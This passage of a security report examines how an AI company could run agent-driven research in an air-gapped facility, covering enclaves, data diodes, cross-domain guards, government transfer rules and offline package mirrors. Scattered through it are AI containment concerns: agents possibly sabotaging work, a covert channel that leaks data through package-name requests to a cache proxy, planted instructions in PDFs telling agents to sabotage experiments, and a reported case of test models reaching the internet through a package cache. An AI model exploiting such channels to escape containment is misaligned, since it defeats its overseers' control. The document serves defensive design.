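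Interpretability research suffers more. Researchers in this field study the numbers inside a model as it works, and much of their work is exploratory. They look at one part of the model, see something odd and write a few lines of code to look closer, which the ban on interactive coding rules out. Moving the numbers to the wider network would not help much, because there are too many of them. A model with 100 layers that each produce 16,384 two-byte values generates about 3.3 MB of internal values for every token, while the token itself is about four bytes of text.

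Staff could instead sign a toolkit of standard operations, such as "average these values over this set of prompts", and let the agents combine them freely. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker can combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. They suggest having the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or allowing only fixed bundles that somebody has checked as a whole. Either would suit a system that repeats the same job. Exploratory research involves a trade-off, because the more useful the toolkit is to a researcher, the more it resembles the open programming environment that the draft prohibits.

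Researchers could also do exploratory work on smaller models in the wider network and take only mature tools into the enclave. This would often work, but it would fail for behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, which might be what a company worried about its own agents cares about most.

The next frontier model is worthless to a thief before training, when its weights are random numbers, but it may be the company's most valuable possession by the end of the run. Under the draft, the company sets capability thresholds to decide which models need enclave protection. It would have to predict before a run starts whether the model will cross a threshold, or else stop partway and move everything. A low threshold would bring many experiments into the enclave, but raising it would leave stronger models on machines that run unreviewed code.

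The right threshold also shifts as methods improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) cites evidence that the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, in two years an experiment with an eighth of the computing of today's largest run would produce a model as good as today's best. The wider network would then be full of models that the company would once have kept in an enclave. That may be acceptable if thieves mainly want the best models of the day, but less so if the worry is that a model above some fixed level is dangerous in anyone's hands.

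The final run may fit the rules because developers already test changes in smaller runs before committing to the big one. They can settle most of the code in the wider network and sign it once. But if something breaks during the final run, the chips may sit idle while staff test and sign a fix. A $500 million run that lasts 100 days costs $5 million a day, so six idle hours would waste $1.25 million. A company can afford that a few times, but it would want reviewers on duty at night.

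Smaller enclave experiments could produce more code than those reviewers can read. Suppose agents propose 100 experiments a day, each with 500 lines of new code. A careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need about 167 hours to review one day's submissions, so the company would need nearly thirty reviewers working six-hour shifts. AI reviewers could do it much faster. But Thiergart and colleagues mention code that attackers write to fool AI reviewers, and a company that suspects its own model of sabotage can hardly let that model approve what runs next to its weights.

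Their draft also describes a less ambitious way to divide the work, in which the frontier model writes a high-level plan and weaker models in the wider network carry it out. This reduces traffic across the inner boundary, but it leaves the coding to models that are worse at it and doesn't help with experiments that have to use the frontier weights.

### Training one model at several sites

The draft requires each enclave to be within a single facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the outbound bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, training one model across distant sites "may prove infeasible".

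When several groups of chips train a model together, each group holds a copy of the model and works out from its own share of the data how the parameters should change. The groups then average their changes, update their copies and start the next step. If they skip the averaging, the copies drift apart. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 TB. With a step every ten seconds, each site would have to send about 1.6 terabits per second.

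Disks can easily hold 2 TB, but a courier can't deliver them every ten seconds. With one delivery a day, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges with the others. This is very different from how ordinary training is usually done, and it is hard to say how much worse the resulting model would be.

Thiergart and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of this kind as a speculative alternative. Reinforcement learning is a reasonable candidate because chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which each site can do alone. The attempts would come from a model up to a day out of date, so some would be less useful. The disks would also need careful guarding, because a thief with an old copy of the weights could use a series of stolen updates to bring it up to date.

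This restriction mainly affects the final run and any fine-tuning too large for one site. Most experiments are separate jobs that don't need to exchange anything while they run. If they don't touch protected weights, a company can spread them over as many sites in the sealed research network as it likes. A company whose biggest campus can hold its biggest run loses little, provided that a campus counts as one facility. The draft does not specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A company that planned to combine several medium-sized data centres for one run would have to change its plans, and it would want to know early because buildings take years.

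### RAND's sealed facility for running finished models

A facility that only runs a finished model, which is called inference, avoids most of these problems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for one at Security Level 5. The design relies on data diodes and divides the facility into strictly separate parts. For the most critical components, it relies on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

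RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, but now argues that companies can build these inference facilities with proven technology. Its view probably changed mainly because the facilities have so little to do. Engineers can remove every feature the job does not require, which leaves less to attack. RAND accepts that this limits general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

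Comer and Young (2026), in their March 2026 slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, used a method from safety engineering to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a state attacker. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every step and feature they could. They ended up with custom systems, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, few people on site and work that can tolerate delays. They also concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

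A research network is harder to seal than an inference facility because research needs general-purpose machines. Researchers produce new software, so freezing the software would stop their work. Whenever somebody changes a program, any proof about it has to be redone, at least in part. Running a model involves a narrow range of messages, mainly prompts and answers, and engineers can design a diode or a verified protocol around them. An experiment may need to move a dataset in an unfamiliar format, a half-trained model or a new kind of log. Training also rewrites the weights, whereas an inference facility only has to read them.

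Even so, the inference design could support part of the research. When an agent tests a method on a small model, the frontier model only answers prompts. A company could run its agents in a facility like RAND's and keep a separate, more flexible enclave for fine-tuning, interpretability and training. A compromised tool in the flexible enclave could still steal the weights held there, so the split would add little secrecy while both places contained the same model. It would add more if the flexible enclave was used mostly for earlier or unfinished versions. Each new model would also require work, since a changed architecture might need new serving software and new proofs.

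### Experiments on connected clusters

The last layout keeps the weights and agents sealed but leaves the experiment cluster on ordinary connected networks. Experiment code goes out and results come back through a *cross-domain guard*, a device that inspects data and passes only approved formats and content between networks of different trust. This would let the company keep renting chips wherever it finds them. By Denain and Wu's figures, at most 77 to 90% of research computing could stay outside. The true amount would be lower because their figures include some synthetic data generation, which has to happen where the weights are if the frontier model writes the data.

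A guard that limits the size and format of what leaves can make stealing the weights very slow, but it can do very little to protect research ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call *algorithmic insights*. An experiment that tests a new training method has to contain the method, so the guard can't remove it. Anyone who has broken into the connected cluster can read the code and, more usefully, see from the results whether the idea works.

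The experiments' results may be worth more than the code. Denain and Wu observe that if most R&D spending goes on exploration, a rival who learns what works could repeat the achievement for a fraction of the cost. By their figures for OpenAI in 2024, about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for final runs, and much of the rest went on finding out what to put in them. Leaving the experiments outside the air gap would expose what most of that money bought. However, the evidence that followers save this much is thin. They should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs, which is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

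The eight-month halving gives another estimate of the stakes, because a thief who obtained a full year of such improvements could get nearly three times as much from the same chips. A state that struggles to buy advanced chips might well prefer those improvements to one set of weights, which will be out of date in a year.

There is still a reasonable case for this layout. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, separate from RAND's levels for weights, and accept that a company may reasonably choose a different level for each. For example, a company might protect its weights at Level 4 and its insights at Level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The lower insight levels are mostly good corporate practice. The top two may require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and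 conversations. A company unwilling to impose all of this might see little point in building a sealed cluster, since a rival could learn the same secret by talking to an employee.

The experts RAND consulted give that argument some support. They rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level. But a break-in at the cluster could expose every experiment at once, while an employee knows only part of the work and may remember it badly. Automation probably also strengthens the case for sealing the cluster. If agents do most of the research, fewer people need to know the details, and more of the secrets sit in code and logs that a sealed network can protect.

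A company could reduce the damage from a break-in by splitting its experiments across clusters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people and systems hold a complete insight, as the central principle for protecting insights. One rented cluster might run only experiments on the order of training data and another only experiments on model architecture, while the company tests the combination inside the air gap. Someone who breaks into one cluster would then not see the full recipe, though each part may still be valuable alone. Splitting the experiments also prevents agents from freely testing how changes interact, which good research often depends on.

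An attacker who controls a connected cluster can also alter the results that go back to the agents. Suppose the company reruns a random 5% of experiments inside the air gap as a check, and the attacker has falsified ten results. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Rerunning every promising result would expose false successes, and a careful company would do that anyway before a large run. But those reruns would miss good ideas that the attacker had made look bad, because they cover only results that look promising.

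An outsider who watches an agent reproduce a public paper with its public code learns little more than that the company is interested in the topic. Experiments like this could run on a connected cluster even if everything original stays in the sealed research network. They would not need a live two-way link, because staff could carry requests out of the sealed network in batches and send results back in through a diode. The agents would have to classify each experiment correctly, though, and a reproduction stops being harmless as soon as an agent adds an idea of its own.

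## How defense and intelligence agencies move data into isolated networks

A sealed research network would have to take in about 620 TB of software, papers, models and data initially and about 1.7 TB a day after that. Military and intelligence agencies have moved data into isolated networks for decades. The US military keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret traffic on separate networks called NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS. This protects the information, but CSIAC, a military information centre, points out that it also keeps information from people who need it to make decisions. To get data across, agencies send it through a one-way device, pass it through a cross-domain guard that inspects it on the way, or have a trained person carry it on a disk.

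### Carrying data by hand

The Defense Security Service's *DSS Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (version 2.0, May 2019) allows only *data transfer agents* to move files at US contractors that handle classified information. The contractor must train these agents, appoint them in writing and keep their number to a minimum.

To bring in a software update, the agent copies it to a disk and scans the disk for malicious code. At the isolated system, the agent tries to write to the disk. If the write succeeds, the disk could pick up secrets, so the agent has to treat it as classified from then on. The agent then scans the disk again, preferably with another vendor's scanner, and copies the update onto the system. A log has to show who asked for the transfer, the file's name and format, where it came from, where it went, how many copies exist and who moved it.

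Other agencies add their own checks. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to quarantine anything that fails a check until somebody has reviewed it (*Data transfers*, 2026). Organisations with secret or top-secret systems must also verify the whole transfer log at least once a month. The Pentagon disables removable drives on computers connected to SIPRNet unless a local official approves their use, according to a checklist rule in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026). Couriers who use discs encrypt them and lock any unused space so that nobody can add data later. Electronic Design reports that two people must stay with such a disc until they destroy it or put it in a safe with two combinations, each known to only one person.

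These procedures were clearly written for small numbers of files. PyPI alone gained about 10,700 files a day in 2025, and logging one day's files by hand would take 178 hours at one minute per file. A research facility would have to generate its logs automatically and have people check them for anything unusual.

Taking data out is much harder than bringing it in. The Defense Security Service's manual calls for two people, an unused disk and a review of every file. The approved formats are plain text, web pages and three kinds of image. A transfer agent may not export a compiled program, but may export its source code after a review, and somebody outside can then compile it. Managers who nominate a transfer agent sign DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020), promising to order exports "only when absolutely necessary".

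Under the manual, agents must also assume that most non-text files are classified, because nobody can judge their contents without intensive technical analysis. Model weights are non-text files, so a company that adopted these rules would need an exception to export a model it had trained inside the isolated network, though it could export a written description of an experiment fairly easily.

### One-way devices and the missing reply

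A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at the outside end and a light sensor at the inside end. Nothing at the inside end can put light into the fibre, so no software fault can make data flow back. Malicious code can still come in through the diode, but as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) explains, it makes it harder for an attacker to break in and then take data out along the same path.

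Most internet transfers depend on replies. The sender splits a file into small numbered pieces called packets, the receiver acknowledges each one that arrives, and the sender repeats any that go missing. A diode blocks the acknowledgements, so the transfer would stall. Operators therefore put a server on each side of the diode. The outside server accepts the file normally, then sends its packets through the diode without waiting for replies. The inside server collects the packets and rebuilds the file.

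The outside server receives no confirmation that the file arrived, so it can't detect whether the inside server is switched off or out of disk space. The inside server also can't signal the sender to slow down, so operators have to choose a speed that the inside server can always handle.

Even a very low loss rate matters for large files. Suppose the outside server sends a 10 GB container image as 10 million packets of 1,000 bytes, and the link loses one packet in a million at random. On average, ten packets are lost, and the chance that the whole image arrives intact is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

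The simplest remedy for lost packets is to send everything twice, which doubles the traffic. A packet is then missing only if both copies are lost, which happens to one packet in a trillion. Over 10 million packets, the chance that any is missing falls to about 1 in 100,000.

An error-correcting code gives much better protection with less traffic. The simplest code adds one extra packet to each group. Each bit in the extra packet shows whether the number of ones in that position across the group is odd or even. If one packet goes missing, the receiver can work out its contents from the others. Stronger codes, such as Reed–Solomon codes, add several extra packets and can replace as many missing packets as they add. Adding five packets to every 100 increases traffic by 5%, and a transfer then fails only if some group of 105 loses at least six. At a random loss rate of one in a million, this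 practically never happens.

In practice, losses are usually clustered. If the inside server pauses and its memory fills up, it may drop thousands of packets in a row, including whole groups. The outside server can spread such losses across groups by sending one packet from each of 1,000 groups, then the next packet from each, and so on. If a burst of 5,000 packets is then lost, which is 40 milliseconds of traffic at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), each group would lose five packets, few enough for the code to replace.

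The inside server must also check that it has rebuilt the file correctly. The outside server calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the entire file, and sends it with the file. The inside server repeats the calculation and rejects the file if the numbers differ. This catches accidental errors, but an attacker could change both the file and the checksum. A digital signature guards against this. OPSWAT, a security vendor, describes a diode system in which a trusted server signs each file before sending it, so the receiving side can detect any later change.

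Error-correcting codes can't recover the missing data if the inside server is down for a day. Staff could carry a list of what is missing out of the facility, but a fast enough link makes this unnecessary. The daily delivery of 1.7 TB would take up about 16% of a 1 Gbit/s link, so the outside server could send each delivery on the day it was ready and again on each of the next three days, and still leave about a third of the link free. The facility could then recover from an outage of up to three days without sending any messages out.

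### Cross-domain guards

A diode controls only which way data moves, while a guard controls what the data may contain. Official documents call a guard a *cross-domain solution*. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon briefing, contrasts guards with firewalls. A firewall connects networks of the same sensitivity and mostly checks the packets themselves. A guard connects networks of different sensitivity. It examines the content, never forwards the original packets and supports only a few services, such as email and file transfer.

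The Australian Signals Directorate requires a guard between any secret or top-secret network and a network in a different security domain. Data going in and data coming out must take separate paths with independent checks, so a two-way guard works like two one-way systems side by side. It allows return traffic, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the inbound checks still has to find another in the outbound ones.

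The *Pattern for Safely Importing Data*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how a guard can make a file safe. The vendor Glasswall sums up the approach as "transform and verify" in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*. The guard converts the file into a much simpler form, and a separate component then checks the result.

Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes how one commercial guard handles a PDF. Software extracts the useful information, such as the words and pictures, and writes it into a simple data structure. Dedicated hardware checks that the structure follows the rules. More software then builds a new PDF from this information, and only the new file enters the protected network.

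The two steps protect against different failures. PDFs are complicated, and a malicious one may exploit a bug in the software that reads it and take control of that software, which could then pass on whatever the attacker wants. The hardware checker only has to parse the simple structure, so its designers can test it far more thoroughly, and a malicious file can't easily reprogram it.

Everfox promises that the new file is "completely free from malicious content", which is too strong a claim when AI agents will read the file. If a paper contains a sentence telling the agent to sabotage its experiment, the guard will copy that sentence into the new PDF, because it is designed to pass on text.

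The NCSC published new guidance in May 2026 and is phasing out the original import and export patterns, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new approach treats the crossing as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data, and it also covers calls to services on other networks. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against thinking of a guard as one box that eliminates risk. The guidance is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks through unknown software flaws and would suffer great harm if one succeeded, which includes a company with frontier weights.

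Guards suit some research material much better than others. Papers and tables of benchmark questions survive conversion with little damage. Software often doesn't, because a program that a guard has taken apart and rebuilt may no longer run. OPSWAT lists disk images, installers and container archives among the files that are difficult or impossible to inspect with ordinary security tools, and recommends opening them in a separate isolated area first. Container images, code and packages would make up more than a quarter of the research facility's daily delivery, so a guard alone would not be enough.

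### What "Raise the Bar" demands

In the US, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which guards are good enough for government secrets. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the agency's cross-domain office writes the requirements, oversees the testing programme and studies threats to guards. Its strategy for improving guards, Raise the Bar, covers every guard that protects US classified information, as well as guards for export.

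According to Adam, the office updates its requirements every year, and a guard must be on the NSA's baseline list before a buyer can connect it to the Pentagon's classified networks. New or modified guards need testing in an approved laboratory. After installation, the owner has to patch the guard regularly, monitor it and renew its accreditation every year. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) got its own guard onto the list after "months of rigorous" laboratory assessment, according to AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*.

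Adam strongly advises buying an existing guard, or adapting one if necessary, because building a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. The manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense says in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* that the requirements have made designs more complex. It predicted that customers would see effects on cost, performance and procedures, and that some vendors would leave the market. Owl sells products that meet such requirements, so it has reason to present them as demanding, but Adam's figures also suggest that they are.

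A few million dollars is trivial for a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, but the development time is a bigger problem. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and a new guard begun at the end of 2026 would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031 at best. An AI company with no government secrets doesn't have to follow Raise the Bar. It could use a product from the list in a way the NSA never approved, but it would then lose much of the assurance that makes the list valuable.

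A plain diode avoids some of this work because it does not interpret content, but it still needs testing. The Australian Signals Directorate requires a high-assurance evaluation for any diode that controls a one-way connection to a secret or top-secret network, and Adam lists separate NSA requirements for one-way devices.

### Disks against links

A 1 Gbit/s link carries 125 MB a second, or 10.8 TB a day. A 10 Gbit/s link carries 108 TB a day and moves a petabyte (1,000 TB) in a little over nine days.

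Fifty hard disks of 20 TB each also hold a petabyte. They weigh about 35 kg, and a courier can drive them across a city in an hour, but filling and emptying them takes much longer. At a typical 250 MB a second, writing one 20 TB disk takes 22 hours. The Defense Security Service's procedure requires staff to write each disk, scan it, carry it inside, scan it again and copy its contents. That makes four full passes over each disk, which take 89 hours even if all fifty disks run at the same time.

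Running all fifty at once also requires fifty drive bays at each step and computers that can send and receive data at 100 Gbit/s. The last column of the table instead assumes ten bays at each step, with staff scanning one batch while they write the next. The link times assume the link runs at full speed, and the disk times exclude the time spent transporting the disks.

| Load | 1 Gbit/s link | 10 Gbit/s link | Disks, with a bay for every disk | Disks, with ten bays per step |
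|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily delivery (1.7 TB) | 3.8 hours | 23 minutes | 7.6 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Initial stock (620 TB) | 57 days | 5.7 days | 3.7 days | 6.5 days |
| One petabyte | 93 days | 9.3 days | 3.7 days | 7.4 days |

Disks are a sensible choice for the initial stock. The company has to carry them in only once, before the agents start work, and it avoids buying a fast link that would later sit mostly idle. A 1 Gbit/s diode is better for daily deliveries because it can send each paper or package as soon as the outside checks are finished, while a disk has to wait for someone to carry it. Even with every full web crawl added, deliveries would total 4.8 TB a day, less than half of the link's capacity.

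A buyer should judge a device by the speed it can sustain in the exact configuration a laboratory has tested, with all its checks switched on, rather than by its advertised speed. A guard that rebuilds every document may well run slower than the cable attached to it. The NSA keeps its library of standards and guidance on government networks, so an AI company would have to ask manufacturers or the agency how the requirements affect speed. Still, the facility needs an average of only 160 megabits per second, or 440 with the web crawls, so it doesn't need an exceptionally fast device.

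### Classified supercomputers and clouds

The US nuclear weapons laboratories are probably the closest existing equivalent to a sealed AI research facility. Their scientists do research on some of the world's largest computers, which run on classified networks. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a set of slides by the engineer who led this work at Sandia National Laboratories, describes transfers between networks by diode and by "sneakernet", meaning a person carrying a disk on foot. Bachicha adds that the laboratories' problems differ from those of the usual guard customer.

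Commercial cloud companies also run separate data centres for secret and top-secret government work. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, announced such a service with Amazon. It handles information up to Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons design (NNSA, 2026). Some companies also operate guards for the government, and Adam reports a strong push to move agencies from local guards to shared ones, which cost less to secure and maintain.

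Government programmers commonly write and test software on an unclassified network, where tools and packages are easy to get, then move it to a classified one. For years, the Pentagon's IT agency did this by burning CDs. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that the agency can now use an Amazon guard to pass data between its unclassified and classified software factories, the systems its programmers use to build and release code. The article says transfers will be faster but gives no figures.

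### AI models on isolated networks

Agencies have already brought commercial AI models into networks like these. The best-documented case is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025, the laboratory announced that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised to install o1, an early reasoning model, or another model from the same series. By the end of August, Venado was running o3, a later model in the series, on its Nvidia chips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

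The transfer itself can't have taken much of those seven months. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of o3, but even a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB, which fits on one disk or crosses a 1 Gbit/s link in under five hours. Moving the computer, approving the software and getting everything to work without a connection to OpenAI presumably took much longer.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon was fast-tracking the move of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Officials also described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. So by 2026 the Pentagon relied on commercial models for classified work and believed it could replace one supplier's models with another's fairly quickly. Approval can still be slow. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*,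 reports that the Pentagon spent months testing ChatGPT's security before allowing it even for unclassified work.

Running a finished model is much simpler than developing one. A product that the software company Palantir announced with Nvidia in June 2026 would let US agencies do some development inside air-gapped systems. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies will be able to train Nvidia's open models there on their own data and keep the resulting weights. They could then keep refining a model with feedback from daily use without sending anything to the supplier. The announcement describes what two vendors are offering and is not evidence of what agencies have achieved. Agencies would also start from a model that Nvidia trained elsewhere, and adapting such a model takes far less experimentation than inventing a better way to train one.

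### How far the comparison holds

Government experience shows that bulk import into isolated networks is feasible. Agencies know how to move large files in by disk, data diode and cross-domain guard, and they have installed commercial AI models on these networks.

The experience of defense and intelligence agencies is much weaker evidence that fast-moving research can happen inside an isolated network. Classified networks usually run software that changes slowly, partly because each change needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, wants organisations to retest a gateway after every configuration change, which is reasonable for a system that carries the same kinds of message for years. But AI agents might invent a new log format every week, and a company would have to make them convert everything to a few approved formats before it crossed a guard.

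New AI data centres can also be far larger than the most powerful traditional supercomputers, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST. At that size, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. AI data centres also take in more outside data and serve more varied users than scientific supercomputers do, which exposes the systems at their edge to more attacks. The draft suggests that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves. Venado was the 19th-fastest computer in the world in August 2025, but a leading AI company would need a sealed cluster many times larger.

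The weapons laboratories don't keep all their research behind an air gap. According to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, classified nuclear weapons systems stay on air-gapped networks, but AI training, scientific modelling and data preparation often take place in less restricted spaces. The laboratories can divide their work this way because much of the science is unclassified. An AI company that regards its training methods as secret can do less of its work outside the air gap.

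Government programmers develop software on open networks, where packages are easy to find, and then move the finished product into closed ones, where the rules for inward transfers are more lenient. An AI company doing research behind an air gap would have to work in the opposite direction. It would experiment inside the closed network, where a missing package can hold up the work. To sell the resulting model, it would then have to move the weights out, and government export rules are designed to stop unreadable files of several terabytes from leaving.

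## Supplying software packages without a network connection

A company can supply software to research agents behind an air gap by stocking the facility with full mirrors of the public repositories, a smaller mirror of selected packages, a prebuilt container image for each project, or source code that the agents compile themselves.

### Choosing what to stock

| Choice | Storage | Freshness | Share of agents' requests met | Checking burden |
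|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mirrors | About 173 TB for PyPI, npm, conda-forge, Debian and Ubuntu | About a day old | Nearly everything on those sites | Over 10,000 new files a day from PyPI alone |
| Selected mirror | Perhaps 10 TB for 2,000 Python packages, at 5 GB each | About a day old | Up to 95% of single packages, but fewer whole experiments | New releases of the chosen packages only |
| Container image per project | 7 to 20 GB each | Fixed on the day of the build | Everything for one project, until an agent changes it | Few images, but each is hard to take apart |
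| Source code built inside | Usually megabytes per package | About a day old, plus compiling time | Most open-source packages, if the right compilers are inside | Readable code, but a great deal of it |

Storing even a full mirror costs little, so the main reason to select packages is to have fewer to check. *Python Package Installation Analysis* (2024) found that 507 packages accounted for 80% of PyPI installs in May 2024, and 2,058 packages for 94.9%, but a selected mirror covers less than these figures suggest. Imports are similarly concentrated, with the 7% most used Python libraries accounting for 90% of imports in the online posts that *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) examined.

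An experiment needs many packages, and a single missing one can stop it. If an experiment needs 30 packages and the mirror has a 94.9% chance of holding each one, independently of the others, all 30 will be present only 21% of the time. The real odds are better because popular packages tend to be used together. Assuming independence, a mirror would have to meet 99.9% of package requests to fully supply 97% of such experiments.

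Download counts also reflect other people's work. The most installed package in May 2024 was boto3, with 1.4 billion installs. It controls Amazon's cloud services, which an air-gapped facility can't reach.

Staff could instead mirror the packages that other packages depend on. *PyPitfall* (2025) traced the dependencies of 378,573 PyPI packages, some through 23 levels, and found only 57,767 distinct packages among them. A mirror of these would cover most indirect dependencies, but it would lack packages that nothing else depends on.

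Even a full PyPI mirror has gaps. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) extracted 39,841 package names from about 799,000 Python scripts and found only 46% of them on PyPI. The true gap is probably much smaller, because some of the missing names must refer to files in the same project, and others differ from the name on PyPI (programs import the vision library opencv-python as "cv2"). But some research code is available only from its authors' repository or a vendor's website, and staff have to collect it separately.

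A container image is the easiest way to reproduce a known project, because somebody has already made its packages work together. It is less useful once an agent needs a library that the image lacks. Compiling source code inside the facility produces programs that match its machines, but large GPU libraries can take hours to compile.

These options work best together. A company could keep full mirrors, provide images for common kinds of experiment, and compile only what has no suitable prebuilt version. To limit the checking, it could scan every file automatically and inspect more closely only the packages that an agent requests. The closer inspection would happen inside the isolated network, so no request would have to leave it.

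### Why a cache proxy is not a mirror

A package mirror keeps working without an outside connection, but a cache proxy fails on any request for a package it has not already fetched. An agent can't see this difference while the connection is up, because both supply packages on request.

A caching proxy still needs an internet connection, even with a high hit rate. About one request in seventy gets past the delivery network in front of PyPI. If a facility's agents made a million requests a day through an equally good cache proxy, about 14,000 would go out to the internet. At ten bits per package name, these requests could carry 140,000 bits a day, enough for eight full descriptions of a new training method. A compromised agent could send more by requesting names that the cache has never seen.

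OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 models it was testing reached the internet through a package cache, the only outside link their environment permitted.

An environment described as offline can still have a link to the internet. *Understanding the Pipeline*, from the US Defense Department's Iron Bank repository of approved container images, describes the environment where the images are built as offline. The build machines can nevertheless get packages from PyPI, npm and two other collections through proxies. This may be reasonable for a public build service, but it would not meet the definition of an air gap.

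A cache is harmless if it fetches only from a mirror inside the boundary. A large facility would probably want several caches, so that thousands of machines don't all download the same files from one server.

### One update cycle

If staff update the facility every night, a mirroring program outside the boundary compares its copy of the public repository with the original and downloads whatever is missing. PyPI Stats, a site that counts package downloads, gives bandersnatch as an example of such a program for PyPI.

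For a full mirror, staff can download everything and let the agents' package managers choose among the versions later. For a selected mirror or a container image, a program called a solver first has to find a set of versions that work together. If one library requires NumPy 2 or later and another requires a version below 2, no such set exists, and somebody has to choose a different version of one of the libraries. The solver must target the Python version, processor and operating system of the machines inside the air gap, because many packages have separate files for each.

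Staff then *pin* the result by recording the exact version of every package and the hash, or cryptographic checksum, of each file. Iron Bank's *Hardening Manifest* gives the example of memcached 1.6.15, a program that keeps data in memory. The manifest lists the file's web address, a name for it and its expected hash. If the downloaded file's hash differs, the build stops.

A matching hash shows that staff have the file they expected, but not who made it. A digital signature can help show who made it, although a malicious author can sign a malicious package. PyPI reports that only 17% of uploads in 2025 came with an attestation, a signed statement about a file's origin. For most of the others, staff can confirm only that their copy matches the one on PyPI.

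The next step is to build any images and compiled packages on a machine with its network switched off. Some installation scripts download extra files without notice, and these scripts fail at this point, when staff can still fetch the missing files and repeat the build. If staff discovered the problem only after moving the packages across the air gap, the agents would have to wait for another transfer.

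The signed batch then goes through the diode. A server inside checks it, copies the files into the mirror, and updates the index last, so agents never see a package before its dependencies have arrived. Keeping each day's index would also let an agent rerun an old experiment with the packages that were available at the time.

If the daily cycle starts at midnight and takes six hours, a package released at a random time waits 12 hours on average for the next cycle and then six hours more. Running the cycle twice a day would cut the average from 18 hours to 12. Urgent security updates would need a faster route.

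### What PyTorch needs underneath it

When an agent on a Linux machine with Python 3.12 installs PyTorch 2.6 from PyPI, where it is named torch, the package manager installs 24 packages. They are torch, the 21 dependencies it lists, and two more that those dependencies need. Thirteen of the 24 come from Nvidia, including cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for neural networks.

PyTorch 2.6 requires exactly version 9.1.0.70 of cuDNN, so users could not install it from a mirror that kept old versions of torch but only the newest cuDNN. All releases of this cuDNN package on PyPI total 87.6 GB, so there is little reason to delete old ones.

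None of the 24 packages contains the GPU driver. According to Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2*, every release of CUDA, the company's platform for GPU programs, requires a minimum driver version. A newer driver can run older programs, but an old driver may not run new ones. For example, a cluster with driver version 570 would run PyTorch 2.6, built for CUDA 12.4, but might not run a library built for CUDA 13.

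This happened to the user who posted *Max doesn't support your current Nvidia GPU driver*. The software stopped with an error because it needed driver 580 and CUDA 13.0, but the machine had a 570 driver. The user had the same problem at two data centres, and neither could upgrade easily. Nvidia publishes compatibility packages that let some older drivers run newer CUDA programs, so a mirror should include them.

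Upgrading the driver adds more dependencies. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the machine may have to compile that part during installation. Nvidia's tool for managing drivers on clusters downloads the packages it needs from the internet by default. In *Allow custom repo configuration for driver container in air-gapped installations*, the Nvidia developer Shiva Krishna Merla explains that without a connection, the installer can't get the kernel header files it needs to compile the driver.

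A local mirror can supply the packages needed to build GPU drivers at an air-gapped site. Nvidia's instructions for such sites require header files for the exact kernel on each machine and the version of the gcc compiler that built that kernel. A cluster that can run Nvidia's precompiled drivers doesn't need this mirror. AMD's *Air-gapped Installation Guide* also calls for headers and compilers, so switching to AMD chips would not remove the need for them.

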